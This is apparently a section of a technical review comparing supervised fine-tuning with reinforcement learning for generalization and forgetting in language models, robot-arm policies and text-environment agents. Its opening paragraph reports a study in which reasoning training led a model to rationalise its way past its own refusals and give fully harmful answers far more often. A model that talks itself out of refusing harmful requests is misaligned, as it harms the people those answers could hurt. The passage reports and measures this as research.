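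Training on long reasoning made Qwen3-14B less safe. The share of 300 harmful requests to which it gave a fully harmful answer rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. When the reasoning was removed from the training examples, the share rose only to 23.3%, so the mathematics itself was not the cause. With the reasoning included, the trained model often began with a warning, then rationalised answering, for instance by calling the request educational. A simple word-matching test found such rationalising in 67.3% of responses, up from 6.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated its own refusal as one.

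They also trained the same model with GRPO, using the same problems and number of updates. Its science score reached at most 51.2%, compared with 63.3% for SFT. But SFT trained on a stronger model's solutions, and the two methods used different amounts of computing power. GRPO scored 19.7% in competition mathematics, compared with 66.0% for SFT, so this run had learned less. Without safety scores for the GRPO models, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning would have avoided the rise in harmful answers.

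### The same comparison on a robot arm

Moving an object differs from writing an answer because each movement changes what the agent sees next. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a simulated arm that has to put an object on a plate. The policy was OpenVLA, a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. One version practised with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, after a short warm-up on 140 demonstrations. The SFT version learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm, and adding more demonstrations did not improve it.

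Training varied the table, the object and the positions. The 15 tests introduced new appearances, new objects and wordings, or new positions and movements. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) later repeated the experiment in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. The results table shows success rates averaged over each group of tests.

| Conditions | SFT, 2025 | Reinforcement learning, 2025 | SFT, 2026 | Reinforcement learning, 2026 |
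|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| New appearances | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| New objects and instructions | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| New positions and movements | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| All 15 new tests | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Reinforcement learning clearly did better in the new conditions, but much of its lead was already there in training. In the 2025 results, it led SFT by 0.16 under training conditions and by 0.21 in the new tests. Its generalisation gap was modestly smaller, at 0.19 compared with 0.24 for SFT.

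The extra advantage came almost entirely from new positions and movements. In one test, where the object jumps to another place during the attempt, the SFT policy succeeded in 29% of attempts and the PPO policy in 75%. The planner's demonstrations contain no failed grasps or moving objects, so the SFT policy often carried on as if nothing had happened. The PPO policy had learned to recover from its many mistakes in training, and its movements covered a wider area and more gripper angles. Policies trained on demonstrations are known to struggle in states the demonstrations don't cover, and the change in the environment made this problem worse. Practice didn't give the same advantage with new appearances, which neither policy could produce by its own actions.

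Practising online did not guarantee success. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO did much worse than PPO, even though both practised online. They suspect that comparing whole groups of attempts works poorly when each action changes the scene.

The lead in the new tests was 0.15 in the 2026 repetition, down from 0.21, mainly because the repetition's SFT policy was better. That policy had trained on only 2,000 demonstrations and for an eighth as many steps. Ren and colleagues got better results from longer SFT, but a shorter run did better here, so no single training length suits every task. Poyarkov and colleagues used only one or two training runs per method, so small differences in their results may be due to chance.

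They also tried to combine SFT and PPO. When PPO started from the finished SFT policy, its success rate for new positions and movements was only 0.51 after a million steps, compared with 0.67 for PPO without the additional SFT. They got better results by starting PPO as before and penalising it for differing from the SFT policy, with a penalty that faded to zero. This version reached 0.77 in the new tests after a million steps, while ordinary PPO took two million.

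### What remains of the claim

Chu and colleagues' observation has held up for the kind of SFT they used, in which the examples contain only short answers under one fixed rule. More of this training can destroy a model's ability to follow another rule, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point can preserve it. Their conclusion that SFT memorises by nature is wrong, because the SFT runs that failed and those that solved 89% of hands under the new card rule had the same training objective and differed only in their examples.

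The amount of data also affects how SFT compares with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several answers to each question, while an SFT dataset often has one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning, with eight answers per question, raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question scored lower. SFT came close when it used about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, and matched reinforcement learning when 98,000 wrong answers were added. Wrong answers may help because many of their steps are right.

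Some of the difference in these tests may come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, the reinforcement-learning model scored 45.7%, while the model trained with SFT on one answer per question from a stronger model scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model must often have failed to answer in the expected format. This is still a failure to generalize, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasoned worse.

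SFT's best results also came partly from reinforcement learning. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, 90% of the answers in the most successful dataset came from the model that had already had reinforcement learning, and in Lin and colleagues' experiment such a model wrote all the worked reasoning. These results show that a model can learn offline what another model discovered online and then handle new rules just as well, but not that SFT would have done so without those answers.

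Reinforcement learning's practical advantage is that it depends less on someone foreseeing what the examples should contain. Chu and colleagues' model kept its ability to follow new rules although nobody had varied the instructions, and the robot arm learned to recover from mistakes that nobody had demonstrated. But reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score answers and a starting model that sometimes succeeds. Planner demonstrations that included failed grasps and displaced objects might give an arm trained with SFT some of the same experience. Neither robot study tried this, so SFT's remaining disadvantage on the robot tasks could be due to its training data.

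## Separating fresh data from reward in language-model training

The card-game comparison changed both where the training answers came from and whether a reward selected among them, so it couldn't show which change mattered. Later experiments that vary the two separately suggest that fresh answers from the current model do most to protect its old abilities, while learning the new task also depends on the reward.

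Some of these experiments measure retention, or how well a model keeps the abilities it had before training, while others measure success on new problems. Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning measure only retention. High retention does not imply success on new problems, since a model that learned nothing would have perfect retention.

### Distance from the original model

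In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or using software tools, and a robot-arm model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success and no penalty for drifting from the original model. For SFT in mathematics and chemistry, a stronger model wrote the answers and the researchers kept only the correct ones. To measure retention, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

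The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), models lost old abilities as they improved on the new task, most sharply in mathematics.

The researchers then looked for a measurement that predicts this loss. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives answer y the probability p(y) and the trained model gives it q(y), the divergence is

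$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is 0 if the two models agree exactly, and grows as the trained model favours answers that were unlikely under the original.

Suppose the original model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, correct answer A with 0.3 and correct answer B with 0.1. A model trained to match the proportions of only the correct samples gives A with probability 0.75 and B with 0.25. Its divergence from the original model is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1) ≈ 0.92. If an outside expert always writes B and SFT copies the expert perfectly, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. Both trained models are always right, but the one trained on B alone has moved much farther from the original.

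Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among models that always answer correctly, the closest to the original model is the one that keeps the correct answers' relative probabilities unchanged. They also prove that policy-gradient training ends at the closest solution the policy can represent, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't fully meet.

In their experiments, the divergence predicted forgetting best when they calculated it in the other direction, from the original model to the trained one. That version is infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to something the original might write. If each trained model in the example still gives 1% probability to every answer missing from its training data, the divergence is 2.09 for the filtered samples, still lower than the 3.25 for B alone.

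The clearest evidence comes from a toy task. A small network first learned to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. The researchers then trained it further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whatever the training method, while the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%. In language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

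In the toy task, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the original network's own answers. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the answers of a network trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as that network. A fixed dataset can therefore protect old abilities if its answers are close to the model's own.

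Other researchers look for the explanation inside the network. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* identifies a small set of internal features that affect performance across tasks. Disabling these features hurt the performance of the model trained with reinforcement learning, and amplifying them in the original model improved its results, including on tasks not used in training. This evidence concerns success on new tasks, whereas the KL result concerns retention.

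### Fresh answers or wrong answers

Unlike ordinary SFT, GRPO also learns from wrong answers. To separate this from the effect of fresh data, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Source of the answers | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models, in a fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

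1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and trains on the correct ones in the same way as SFT. SimPO trains on pairs of correct and wrong answers. The two methods that used fresh answers caused little forgetting, much less than the two that used fixed answers. Learning from wrong answers made little difference to forgetting.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with larger models and different tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or play Countdown, an arithmetic game. The answers used for SFT came from a much larger Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task in percentage points, and then the average loss on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

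| Model and method | Following instructions | Knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

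REINFORCE is an older policy-gradient method that uses the raw reward instead of comparing each answer with the rest of its group. Models trained with it forgot little, but they often learned little too, which makes retention easy. GRPO's result on Countdown is more impressive because the Llama model gained 60 points there and lost nothing elsewhere. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

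### How fresh the answers have to be

The SFT answers in these comparisons came from other models and did not change during training. To separate these two factors, Chen and colleagues had the initial model write five answers to each question and used the correct ones for SFT. A small Llama model trained this way on knowledge questions still lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO.

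They then had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data. With two sizes of Qwen model, on instructions and knowledge questions, this version of SFT matched or beat ordinary SFT on the trained task and caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO. It generates new answers far less often than GRPO, which does so at every step.

It is puzzling that training on the initial model's own correct answers failed, because in the example with answers A and B, keeping those answers made the model always right while staying closest to the initial model. The reason is probably that a real question has an enormous number of possible answers, and the dataset contained at most five of them. Repeated training on so few teaches the model their exact wording, not just a preference for correct answers. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then improved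 less on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

Refreshing the data once per pass isn't always enough, either. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, wanted to shorten a model's reasoning without making it less accurate. They began with GRPO, removed the penalty for drifting and replaced the advantage with a reward r of 1 for a correct answer within 3,500 tokens and 0 otherwise. Apart from a correction for length, the update becomes

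$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

Answers with a reward of 0 add nothing to the sum, so what remains is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the answers that pass the filter. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this training cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer length from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

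For comparison, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed batch of filtered answers that they replaced only after the equivalent of 50 training steps. The model's answers became only slightly shorter, and its accuracy fell substantially. This experiment measured performance on mathematics, not retention, so it doesn't contradict the result with answers refreshed on each pass. It suggests that how fresh the data must be depends on what the training is meant to change.

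### Doubts about the KL account

Chen and colleagues also measured the divergence in their experiments. GRPO had low divergence and little forgetting, as expected. But across all their measurements on two small models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. When the small Llama model learned knowledge questions, training on its own initial answers produced a divergence of 39.3, compared with 48.4 for the larger model's answers, yet the model forgot more when trained on its own.

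Pooling different tasks may partly explain the weak correlation. The divergence was far higher on Countdown than on the other two tasks for every method, even GRPO, which forgot almost nothing there. Each estimate also used only 100 examples. The divergence still looks useful for comparing methods on one task, but the reversed order on the knowledge questions shows that it doesn't fully determine forgetting.

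Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a simulation in which two peaks in a probability distribution represent the old and new abilities. The SFT-like objective spread probability to cover the new target and took some from the old peak, whose overlap with its target fell by 0.12. The RL-like objective moved the new peak and left the old one largely unchanged. When the simulation started with a single peak, however, the RL-like objective lost more of the old ability than the SFT-like one, 0.70 compared with 0.64. It also began to lose the old ability when the new target was farther away. Fresh data may therefore protect a model less when the new task is very unlike anything it can already do.

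### Offline, semi-online and online preference training

Preference training offers a cleaner test of freshness, because the same method can use old or new answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example contains a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and training minimises

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

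Here π_ref is a reference model, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't require the current model to write the answers, so researchers can collect all the pairs in advance.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) had already reported a clear advantage for online preference training. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the gap by itself. Models trained offline became better at telling which of two answers was preferred, but worse at writing answers. This is possible because the training loss can fall when the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the preferred one doesn't become more likely.

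In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the model writing the answers to match the model being trained. In the offline version, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all its answers before this training began. The source of the reward stayed the same across versions. For mathematics, it was a program that checked answers, and for ordinary requests, it was a learned model that scored replies. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges replies to requests.

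| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, refreshed every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

Refreshing the answers every 100 steps roughly doubled offline DPO's gain on both sets of mathematics problems, and refreshing them more often brought no clear further gain. Some delay between refreshes also makes training more efficient, because many computers can generate answers in parallel without waiting for each update. DPO and GRPO did about equally well in mathematics, so the choice between them mattered less than whether the data were fresh.

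The gain in win rate is larger but harder to interpret, since the judge may share some preferences with the model that supplied the reward. All these tests measure the model's performance on new examples of the kind of task it had trained for, and none of them measures retention.

### Fresh answers without a reward

Many tasks have expert examples but no reliable way to score a new answer. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to use fresh data in such cases. One copy of the model, the student, sees only the question x and writes an answer. Another copy, the teacher, also sees an expert's answer c to the same question. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's on the text the student has just written. In its basic form, it minimises

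$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

On the tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of problems by itself and 100% when it saw the expert's answer. With the answer, the model acts as the teacher, and its probabilities stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 after ordinary SFT. The teacher therefore adapts the expert's solution to the model's own way of writing.

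To test retention, the researchers trained a model on chemistry, tool use and medical questions in turn. The model kept each skill while learning the next when it was trained with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning its earlier skills faded as soon as the next task began.

They taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training data ended, then tested it on new questions. On direct questions about the disasters, self-distillation got 89% completely right and SFT 80%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. The indirect questions required new uses of facts from the training material, so they test generalisation more directly than the retention experiments do, though the change from training is modest.

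A better teacher explains only part of the improvement. When the same teacher wrote a fixed dataset, the student did better than with ordinary SFT but worse than with fresh answers. This parallels the Atari experiments, where a passive agent improved when part of its data came from its own play.

Self-distillation depends on how well the model can use an example. On the chemistry task, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven with 14 billion. It needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. It also had trouble making large changes, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning if the model didn't already do so.

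A cheaper alternative is to rewrite the expert's answers in advance so that they resemble the model's own. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, let the model attempt each problem once and keep its correct answers. For the others, they combine two predictions at each token, one from the model with the expert's answer in view and one from the model without it:

$$\log p = (1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{with answer}} + \lambda \log p_{\text{without answer}}$$

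before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The weight λ rises when the prediction with the answer in view is uncertain. The model then follows its own style where many wordings would do, and the expert's answer where the next token matters.

Before further training, the instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 33.5% on competition mathematics. SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, lowered this to 30.1%, while SFT on the rewritten data raised it to 36.6%. The rewritten data helped less with retaining general reasoning ability. The average score on two general reasoning tests was 61.8% originally, 59.9% after ordinary SFT and 60.3% after SFT on the rewritten data. Because the data stayed fixed during training, much of the benefit for mathematics was available offline, but the researchers didn't compare the method with fully online reinforcement learning.

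### Choosing suitable examples

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning generalizes better than SFT because it trains mostly on questions of medium difficulty. GRPO learns nothing from a question when the model's answers to it are all right or all wrong, while SFT trains on every question.

To test this idea, they had Qwen vision-language models attempt each training example eight times. They called an example easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise, then ran SFT on each group separately. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training on hard photographs raised accuracy on new photographs of the same objects by 7.1 points but cut accuracy on artistic pictures of objects by 14.1 points. Training on medium examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the new photographs and 1.4 points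 on the artistic pictures.

They then compared complete training runs on four tests with unfamiliar images or descriptions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6% after ordinary SFT, 59.5% after GRPO, 60.4% after SFT on medium examples and 61.1% after SFT on easy and medium examples. (The paper gives the last average as 62.1%, but its four scores average 61.1%.) These results show that SFT on a fixed dataset can beat GRPO in new conditions if the hard examples are removed.

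This account overlaps with the one based on distance from the original model. The model failed to answer each hard example correctly in eight attempts, so learning the correct answer probably requires a large change. Hard examples also produced the largest updates during training. Removing them may help partly because the remaining answers are closer to the model's own.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested the selection account in a setting where every training answer came from the model. The task was to apply several filters and transformations to a range of whole numbers and report a result such as the sum. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the original Qwen model wrote 192 answers to each of up to 100 problems, and SFT used only the correct ones. In the main comparison, this method and GRPO used the same 73 problems, which the original model solved on some attempts and failed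 on others.

On new problems of the same kind, the original model scored 67.3%, rejection sampling 66.9% and GRPO 77.8%. Selecting the 73 problems didn't help rejection sampling, which had scored 69.6% with the full set of 100. Before training, Chaudhry predicted that the selection would recover most of GRPO's advantage, so the result is good evidence against selection as the main explanation on this task. It is weaker evidence against Lu and colleagues' result, because a dataset of the model's own correct answers contains few hard examples to begin with.

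Sampling new answers from the current model in three rounds raised the score to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. The rest of the gap could come from GRPO's sampling of new answers at each of 300 steps, or from its use of wrong answers. Wrong answers made little difference to retention, but they may still matter for learning a new task. On longer and harder problems, GRPO's lead was only three points and could be due to chance. More than a third of its answers there ran into the length limit, so the comparison can't show whether its advantage carries over.

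Chaudhry also kept the fresh data and changed the reward, training once with each reward on the full set of problems. With a reward for correct answers, GRPO reached 78.7%. With a reward for stating a final answer in the right form, correct or not, it reached 63.7%. With a random reward, it fell to 47.7%, almost 20 points below the original model, even though the model was still learning from its own fresh answers.

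## Language-model agents moved to environments they were not trained in

An agent that moves from a shopping site to a simulated house faces different goals, commands and replies, which is a bigger change than a new rule in the same card game. Two studies from early 2026 trained language models online in one text environment and tested them in others. In both, scores in the training environment rose by tens of points. In other environments, one study found an average gain of about three points and the other found losses. Neither study trained an offline agent for comparison, so the results mainly concern how well success in one environment predicts success in another.

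### Five text environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent in one of five environments and tested it in all five. One was WebShop, the simulated shop that Mediratta and colleagues used in their offline experiments.

| Environment | Task | Commands | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buy a product that matches a request | Search, click | 200 |
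| SearchQA | Answer a question using a search engine | Search, answer | 400 |
| TextCraft | Make an item in a text version of Minecraft | Get, craft, check inventory | 100 |
| ALFWorld | Do a household chore, such as putting two knives in a drawer | 13, such as open, take and heat | 200 |
| BabyAI | Find or pick up an object in a grid world described in words | 10, such as turn left and pick up | 90 |

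The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. In the test, each agent attempted every task eight times, with up to 20 turns per attempt, and the researchers averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 100. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, while the other three give credit only for complete success.

### From easy tasks to hard ones, and from one environment to another

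Within an environment, the agents' skills carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones. Xi and colleagues rated tasks as easy or hard by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, that model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The 3B model improved even more in ALFWorld, from 8.0 to 82.0. Averaged over the five environments, training on easy tasks raised scores on hard ones by 45 points for the 3B model and 40 for the 7B model, roughly nine tenths of the gain from training on the hard tasks themselves.

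The agents improved much less in other environments. The next table shows the held-in gain (the improvement on new tasks in the training environment) and the held-out gain (the average improvement in the other four environments).

| Trained in | 3B, held-in | 3B, held-out | 7B, held-in | 7B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 72.6 | 6.3 | 57.9 | 4.7 |
| SearchQA | 18.1 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 5.9 |
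| TextCraft | 59.4 | −0.7 | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 78.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | 24.7 | 1.4 | 21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | 50.7 | 3.3 | 41.5 | 3.4 |

These figures come from the raw scores. The paper also lists ten overall gains across all five environments, but one is wrong. It gives 4.56 for the 3B model trained on SearchQA, but the raw scores give 7.37.

To see whether a larger held-in gain goes with a larger held-out gain, we can calculate the correlation between them:

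$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here x_i is the held-in gain from training environment i, y_i is the held-out gain, and the bars mark averages. The result is 79.9 / (55.4 × 5.72) ≈ 0.25 for the 3B model and 0.28 for the 7B model.

Both correlations are weak and positive, but five points are too few to estimate them precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.25 from five points runs from about −0.8 to 0.9. Removing BabyAI alone changes the 7B model's correlation from 0.28 to −0.64. Combining the two models would not give ten independent points, because they trained in the same environments.

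The size of a held-in gain also depends on how much room the model had to improve. The 3B model already scored 61.8 in BabyAI, so it could gain at most 38.2 points there, while in ALFWorld it could gain up to 86.8.

### Some environments were easier to transfer to

The same scores show a clearer pattern when we group them by test environment. This table gives the average change in each environment for the four agents trained elsewhere.

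| Tested in | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +6.6 | +3.9 |
| SearchQA | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| TextCraft | +6.2 | +4.2 |
| ALFWorld | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| BabyAI | +4.4 | +10.6 |

Xi and colleagues suggest that SearchQA and ALFWorld are hard to transfer to because they accept only exact commands and give little feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command. But the paper's list gives TextCraft and ALFWorld the same properties, and agents trained in other environments usually improved in TextCraft. The explanation must therefore depend on something the list leaves out, such as how helpful the error messages are.

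The averages combine large gains and large losses. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details and found the right product. Training the same model on BabyAI instead lowered its WebShop score to 10.3. The conference version of the paper, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls transfer "unstable", which describes these results better than the earlier version's "weaker".

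Xi and colleagues think the BabyAI result occurs because the agent comes to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI shows at every turn, then struggles without it. However, BabyAI training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so the list can't be harmful in every case.

In a Stanford course project, *CS224R Final Report*, Liu and Sjoqvist tested the explanation by training the 3B model on BabyAI twice, once with the list and once without. Both versions improved by about five percentage points in BabyAI and still did fairly well when the list was missing from the test. Neither improved in ALFWorld. These results are evidence against a strong dependence on the list within BabyAI, but they are weak evidence about transfer. The model solved only 1.3% of ALFWorld games before training, or one in 80, so its score could hardly fall. The project also didn't include WebShop,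 where the large drop had occurred.

### Training in a second environment

Xi and colleagues then trained each 7B agent in a second environment, covering all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The agents' scores in their first environment fell by an average of only 2.0 points. The largest loss was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

According to the paper, these agents did at least as well in the second environment as agents trained only there, but its table shows this for only five of the 20 pairs. On average, they scored 2.3 points lower, a small difference.

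Training in a second environment added little to scores in the three that remained unseen. Over all 20 pairs, the average gain in unseen environments was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. The order of training sometimes mattered, but its effect varied between test environments. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order, but a WebShop score almost 11 points lower.

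Finally, the researchers trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture of tasks. The two approaches reached similar scores, though the agents trained sequentially forgot some of what they had learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA. These results are useful to someone who knows where the agent will work, but they don't measure transfer, because no environment was held out of training.

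Other agents have forgotten more, even without changing environments. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a programming agent that was no longer trained on certain tasks after it did well on them. Over the next 150 training steps, its average reward on those tasks fell by about ten points on a 100-point scale. The training score didn't reflect this loss because it covered only the tasks still in use. Some of the loss came from badly formatted or unfinished attempts, which rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200 on one set of tasks.

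### A study in which scores fell elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that scores in other environments usually fell as training went on. They used ALFWorld, WebShop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory where the agent does tasks such as testing whether a substance conducts electricity.

Their model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama that at first almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. A score near zero can't fall, so they prepared two versions of the model. The RL-prepared version trained on WebShop for 20 steps. The SFT-prepared version trained on expert demonstrations in SciWorld and on the RL-prepared version's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained each version with GRPO in one environment for 150 steps and repeated every experiment three times. The table shows the SFT-prepared version's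 success rates in percent.

| Trained in | Held-in gain | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | – |
| SciWorld | 20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |

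All 12 held-out scores fell. The model had already trained on ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, so some of the losses there are due to forgetting. It had not trained on Sokoban, and its scores there also fell, by 2.1 to 5.1 points.

Here the correlation between held-in gain and held-out change is −0.91, so training in environments with larger held-in gains tended to cause larger held-out losses. Four data points are even weaker evidence than five, but longer training runs show the same pattern. When Liu and colleagues doubled the training time in Sokoban, the held-in gain rose from 35.7 to 68.4 and the average held-out loss rose from 3.7 to 4.7. In SciWorld, extending training from 150 to 240 steps raised the gain from 20.2 to 41.8 and the loss from 2.2 to 4.0.

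### Longer descriptions and harder plans

Liu and colleagues proposed that two properties make a training environment less harmful to other skills. State information richness is the amount of information the agent has to process at each step, which they measured by the number of characters in the description. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a successful series of actions, which they measured by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps.

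| Environment | Characters per description | Average steps | Success rate before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 18.0 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 14.1 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 21.9 |

SciWorld and Sokoban, which caused the smallest losses, have long descriptions and the highest step counts. WebShop has long descriptions but needs little planning, and ALFWorld has short descriptions. Liu and colleagues argue that agents learn to pick out what matters from long descriptions and to think ahead from tasks that are hard to plan, and that both habits are useful in other environments.

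They also argue that realism matters less. ALFWorld resembles SciWorld, since in both the agent walks between rooms and handles objects. Yet the agent trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, succeeded in 13.0% of SciWorld tasks, against 10.0% for the agent trained on ALFWorld. The score before training was 18.0%, so training on Sokoban lowered it less than training on ALFWorld did. This advantage disappeared with longer training. Once the Sokoban agent had improved more in its own training environment than the ALFWorld agent had in ALFWorld, its SciWorld score was 9.7%. It was still ahead in WebShop, with 36.9% against 30.5%.

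Another problem is that the measure of planning complexity mainly reflects how often the model failed. It is an average number of steps, most attempts failed, and each failure counted as 50 steps. In Sokoban, the 86% of attempts that failed contribute about 43 of the 44 steps. Ranking the four environments by average steps or by failure rate gives the same order. The results therefore fit equally well with the simpler explanation that an environment does less harm if the model finds it hard. With only four environments, many other differences between them would fit as well.

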